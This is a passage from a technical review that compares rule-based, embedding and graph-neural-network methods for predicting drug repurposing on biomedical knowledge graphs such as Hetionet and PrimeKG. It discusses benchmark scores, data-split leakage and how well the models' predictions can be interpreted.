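In one use case, XG4Repo ranked breast cancer first and lung cancer second for the chemotherapy drug epirubicin. Breast cancer was one of the hidden treatments. Hetionet doesn't list lung cancer as a use of epirubicin, but the drug database DrugBank does, so this correct prediction would count as a mistake under MRR. For both cancers, the highest-scoring rule was the one about shared side effects, which PoLo's agent also favoured.

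The use cases also include a harmful prediction. AnyBURL, with either maximum or noisy-or aggregation, and SAFRAN all rank osteoporosis among the top ten predicted new uses for prednisone, even though prednisone can cause it. MRR penalizes this error no more than a harmless one.

### One program, two scores

AnyBURL's MRR was 0.322 in one study and 0.520 in the other, a larger difference than between AnyBURL and any embedding model in the table. An easier test set probably doesn't fully explain this, because MINERVA scored about the same in both studies. The larger training set could have helped AnyBURL more than MINERVA, but how the researchers ran AnyBURL probably mattered too.

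Liu and colleagues let AnyBURL learn rules for 500 seconds and otherwise kept its default settings, because they thought it needed little tuning. They tuned the other models, but searched a wider range of settings for some than for others. They allowed vectors of up to 256 numbers for the embedding models but only up to 32 for R-GCN, which may have contributed to its last place.

The treatment of ties can also change a rule learner's measured accuracy. Suppose one rule gives ten diseases the same top score and only one of them is right. An evaluator could rank the right disease 1st, 10th or 5.5th (the average), and its reciprocal rank, which is averaged into MRR, would be 1, 0.1 or 0.18. Embedding models rarely have this problem because their scores almost never tie.

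Embedding models can improve just as much when researchers run them differently. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) responds to an earlier study that found embeddings of limited use on biomedical graphs. It reports Hits@10 three times as high as in previous work on the same graph, BioKG, and adds a rule-based method to make the predictions interpretable. A threefold gain on Hetionet would put the embedding models above nearly every rule learner in the table. There is no evidence that such a gain is possible there, but their low scores don't rule it out.

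### Results on other graphs

Tu and colleagues compared seven methods on MIND, a version of MechRepoNet that marks approved drug uses separately. They trained the models on 80% of these uses and tested them on 10%. They also took the top predicted disease for each of 25 randomly chosen drugs and searched the literature for evidence that the drug helps with it.

| Method | Kind | MRR | Top predictions with support |
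|---|---|---|---|
| probCBR | Path-based | 0.256 | 12 of 25 |
| TransE | Embedding model | 0.160 | 18 of 25 |
| RotatE | Embedding model | 0.140 | 12 of 25 |
| ComplEx | Embedding model | 0.082 | 17 of 25 |
| Rephetio | Path-based | 0.082 | 12 of 25 |
| DistMult | Embedding model | 0.039 | 16 of 25 |
| CBR | Path-based | 0.013 | 7 of 25 |

The method with the highest MRR, probCBR, collects path patterns from similar drugs, as DBR-X does. It then estimates how reliable each pattern is, so it works much like a rule learner whose confidences depend on the drug. Rephetio is the metapath method of Himmelstein and colleagues.

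TransE overtakes probCBR in the literature check. The difference of six could be chance, since the check covered only 25 drugs. It may also arise because MRR measures how well a model reproduces approved uses, while the literature check also counts unapproved uses, which drug repurposing aims to find. Rephetio made the largest number of harmful suggestions, with five top predictions that could make the disease worse.

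The ranking of the embedding models also changes between graphs. DistMult beat TransE on Hetionet but had a quarter of TransE's MRR on MIND. A ranking on one biomedical graph is therefore weak evidence for the ranking on another, even within a single family of models.

Aisopos and Paliouras (2023) do report a trade-off in *Comparing methods for drug–gene interaction prediction on the biomedical literature knowledge graph*. They built a graph from papers about lung cancer and used models to predict whether a drug and a gene interact. The table shows F1 for three ratios of real to false pairs in the data.

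| Model | 1:1 | 1:10 | 1:54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 0.58 | – | – |
| Random forest on path features | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| TransE with a classifier | – | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| R-GCN | – | 0.84 | 0.71 |

AnyBURL had good precision, at 0.86, but recognized only 44% of the real interactions. It was never compared with TransE or R-GCN at the same ratio, but it would probably have come last, because the random forest easily outperformed it and both black boxes outperformed the random forest.

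The comparison put AnyBURL at a disadvantage in one respect. Aisopos and Paliouras fed TransE's vectors into a separate classifier trained to tell real pairs from false ones, while AnyBURL had to rely on its own confidences. They also tried using the embedding models' own scores directly, but left out the results because they were so low.

The random forest is also a doubtful example of an explainable model. Its 586 inputs are readable counts of path patterns and of entity and relation types, but it combines them through 100 decision trees. Aisopos and Paliouras explained its predictions post hoc, by training a single tree to imitate it.

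OpenBioLink's LinkExplorer covers Hetionet, OpenBioLink and PheKnowLator. In the abstract of their 2022 article, its developers call SAFRAN's results on large biomedical graphs "highly competitive". That agrees with SAFRAN's later result on Hetionet, but the phrase does not show which black-box models SAFRAN beat or by how much.

### What a random split gives away

The random forest's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.59 only because the data contained more false pairs. A real search is far more imbalanced than 1:54. In TxGNN's graph, known treatments make up about 0.007% of all possible drug–disease pairs. A model can therefore perform much better on balanced tests than in practice.

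A test can also become too easy when a method leaves out the difficult cases. Tu and colleagues combined their seven methods by keeping only the diseases that all seven ranked in the top 100 for a drug. The MRR rose to 0.979, compared with 0.161 when they kept every method's predictions. But only 83 right and 68 wrong predictions remained after the filtering, and with such short lists even a poor ranking would have scored well.

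Random splits can also leave a near-copy of the hidden fact in the training data. In an example from Liu and colleagues, PoLo predicts that ergocalciferol treats psoriasis because it resembles calcidiol, which resembles calcipotriol, which treats psoriasis. All three compounds are forms of vitamin D or closely related to it. If the training data included "calcipotriol treats psoriasis" and the test data included the same fact about a related compound, a model could get the test fact right by copying. The lung cancer graph may have a more direct version of this problem, since its text-mined "interacts with" links could already include some of the interactions the models were supposed to predict.

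Near-copies shared between training and test data probably narrow the differences between models, because both a very simple rule and an embedding model can exploit them. The OpenBioLink benchmark is therefore designed to provide a standard split with as little of this leakage as possible.

### TxGNN and diseases without treatments

Hiding all the treatments of a disease makes this kind of copying much harder. Huang and colleagues tested TxGNN on three kinds of split and measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve. When they hid random drug–disease pairs, TxGNN scored 0.913 and the next best model, a GNN called HAN, scored 0.873. When they hid all the treatments of randomly chosen diseases, TxGNN's lead for indications (diseases a drug treats) grew to 19%.

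The strictest split held out a whole disease area, such as adrenal gland or autoimmune diseases, by removing every treatment in the area from the training data, along with similar diseases and some of the links to biology. TxGNN's lead over the next best model ranged from 0.5% to 59.3% across nine areas, with an average of 25.7%. The abstract gives a larger figure, 49.2%, for indications "under stringent zero-shot evaluation", meaning the model has seen no treatment for the disease. The area-by-area results are the better guide because they show how much the lead varies.

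None of the eight competing methods was a rule learner. Four were statistical or network measures, three were GNNs, and one was BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. BioBERT was the strongest competitor for indications in seven of the nine areas, but it may have had an unfair advantage, since the papers it learned from could mention the hidden treatments. TxGNN beat other black boxes on diseases without treatments, but this doesn't show that a rule learner would do worse.

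### Which rules still work?

When a disease has no treatment, rules that pass through another drug for it have no groundings. Six of the ten rules that Liu and colleagues gave PoLo are of this kind, including the two with the highest confidence. Three of the other four pass through genes. The binding rule has by far the highest confidence of the four, and the rest have confidences of 0.04 or less.

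XG4Repo's rules suggest a smaller loss. The table lists the seven highest-scoring rules for epirubicin and breast cancer.

| Reason to expect that the drug treats the disease | Score | Needs another treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a side effect with a drug that treats it | 1,793 | Yes |
| Upregulates a gene that is expressed in the affected tissue | 1,007 | No |
| Upregulates a gene that regulates an associated gene | 636 | No |
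| Upregulates the same gene as a drug that treats it | 412 | Yes |
| Treats another disease that shares a gene with it | 378 | No |
| Upregulates a gene that is less active in the affected tissue | 202 | No |
| Upregulates a gene that is more active in the affected tissue | 200 | No |

If breast cancer had no known treatment, five of the seven rules would still apply, and they supply 52% of the total score. For lung cancer, the figure is 50%. But some of this evidence is weak. The last two rules rely on opposite facts about the tissue yet have almost the same score, so the direction of the effect apparently made no difference.

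The rule about a shared gene is more promising, because it uses the same kind of evidence as TxGNN's borrowing from similar diseases. A rule learner can express part of this as

treats(X,Y) if treats(X,D) and associated(G,D) and associated(G,Y)

Here D is another disease that drug X already treats. AMIE would miss this rule at its default length limit, but AnyBURL and XG4Repo can find it. TxGNN still has an advantage because it uses the number of genes two diseases share, which AnyBURL's rule does not.

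How much accuracy a rule learner loses also depends on whether it ranks diseases or drugs. In the Hetionet tests, the model ranks diseases for a drug, so an untreated disease competes with treated ones whose scores the side-effect rule still raises. When a clinician wants the best drug for an untreated disease, the same rules stop applying to every candidate, so the order of the drugs may change much less. A rule learner could therefore do better on TxGNN's task than its Hetionet rules suggest. But the strictest split also removes similar diseases and some biological links, which would weaken the gene rules too.

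### GNNs that follow paths

Newer GNNs combine some of the strengths of both families. In *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, Hu, Oleshko and colleagues adapt NBFNet, a network that computes a vector for a pair of entities from all the paths between them. A path from a drug to a disease through a shared gene contributes directly to the pair's vector, so BioPathNet keeps information that a GNN with separate vectors for the drug and the disease can lose.

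Hu and colleagues tested BioPathNet on five disease areas of PrimeKG, hiding the treatments as in TxGNN's strictest split.

| Disease area | MRR | Hits@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adrenal gland | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Cell proliferation | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Anaemia | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Mental health | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Cardiovascular | 0.23 | 0.30 |

They report that BioPathNet beats or matches existing methods across their tasks, which also include predicting gene functions. The scores above vary so much between disease areas that an average would depend heavily on which areas a study includes. They also aren't comparable with the Hetionet results, because both the graph and the hidden facts differ.

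The press release, idw's *BioPathNet* (2026), calls BioPathNet "interpretable AI", but the model does not list rules. It turns paths into vectors and feeds them to a neural network, so the paths it displays need the same tests of faithfulness as TxGNN's. An experiment by Hu and colleagues on cell proliferation raises doubt about these paths. They removed the five most common types of link one at a time. Removing all the links between proteins did not noticeably change the predicted treatments, and only removing the links between diseases and symptoms had even a modest effect. Either other links carry the same information as the protein links, or a displayed path through interacting proteins would often be unnecessary for the prediction.

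Other recent systems also combine black-box models with rules or paths. *BioMedReasoner* uses NBFNet to fill gaps in a graph before it searches for explanatory paths. *Analogy-based Knowledge Graph Completion Combined with Rule Mining* (Wang, 2025) uses an embedding model to find similar facts and learns rules only from those. This method beat the embedding model RotatE on some tasks, depending on the graph and relation type.

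### When is there a trade-off?

The Hetionet results give no reason to choose a black-box model for its accuracy when the goal is to find more drugs for diseases that already have some. This conclusion would be firmer if someone tested XG4Repo and a well-tuned recent GNN on the same data split.

Accuracy can fall when the rule set is kept short enough to read. Liu and colleagues also ran AnyBURL on two general graphs, once with all its rules and once with only those that form a path between the two entities. Many of the excluded rules are narrow ones about a named entity. Excluding them all lowered the MRR from 0.432 to 0.362 on FB15k-237 and from 0.527 to 0.482 on WN18RR. With all its rules, AnyBURL was within 0.02 of the best embedding model on the first graph and ahead of every other model on the second. On Hetionet, XG4Repo did at least as well as SAFRAN with only 100 general rules, perhaps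 because it had to learn just one relation. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on the task, and the lung cancer study suggests that it can be large when a model has to make yes-or-no decisions from text-mined links.

For diseases with no treatment, it is unknown how much accuracy rule learners give up, if any. Researchers could measure this by running AnyBURL and XG4Repo on TxGNN's disease-area splits, removing the same links and spending the same effort on tuning each model. They should also include a baseline that ranks drugs only by their number of known uses, to check for degree bias.
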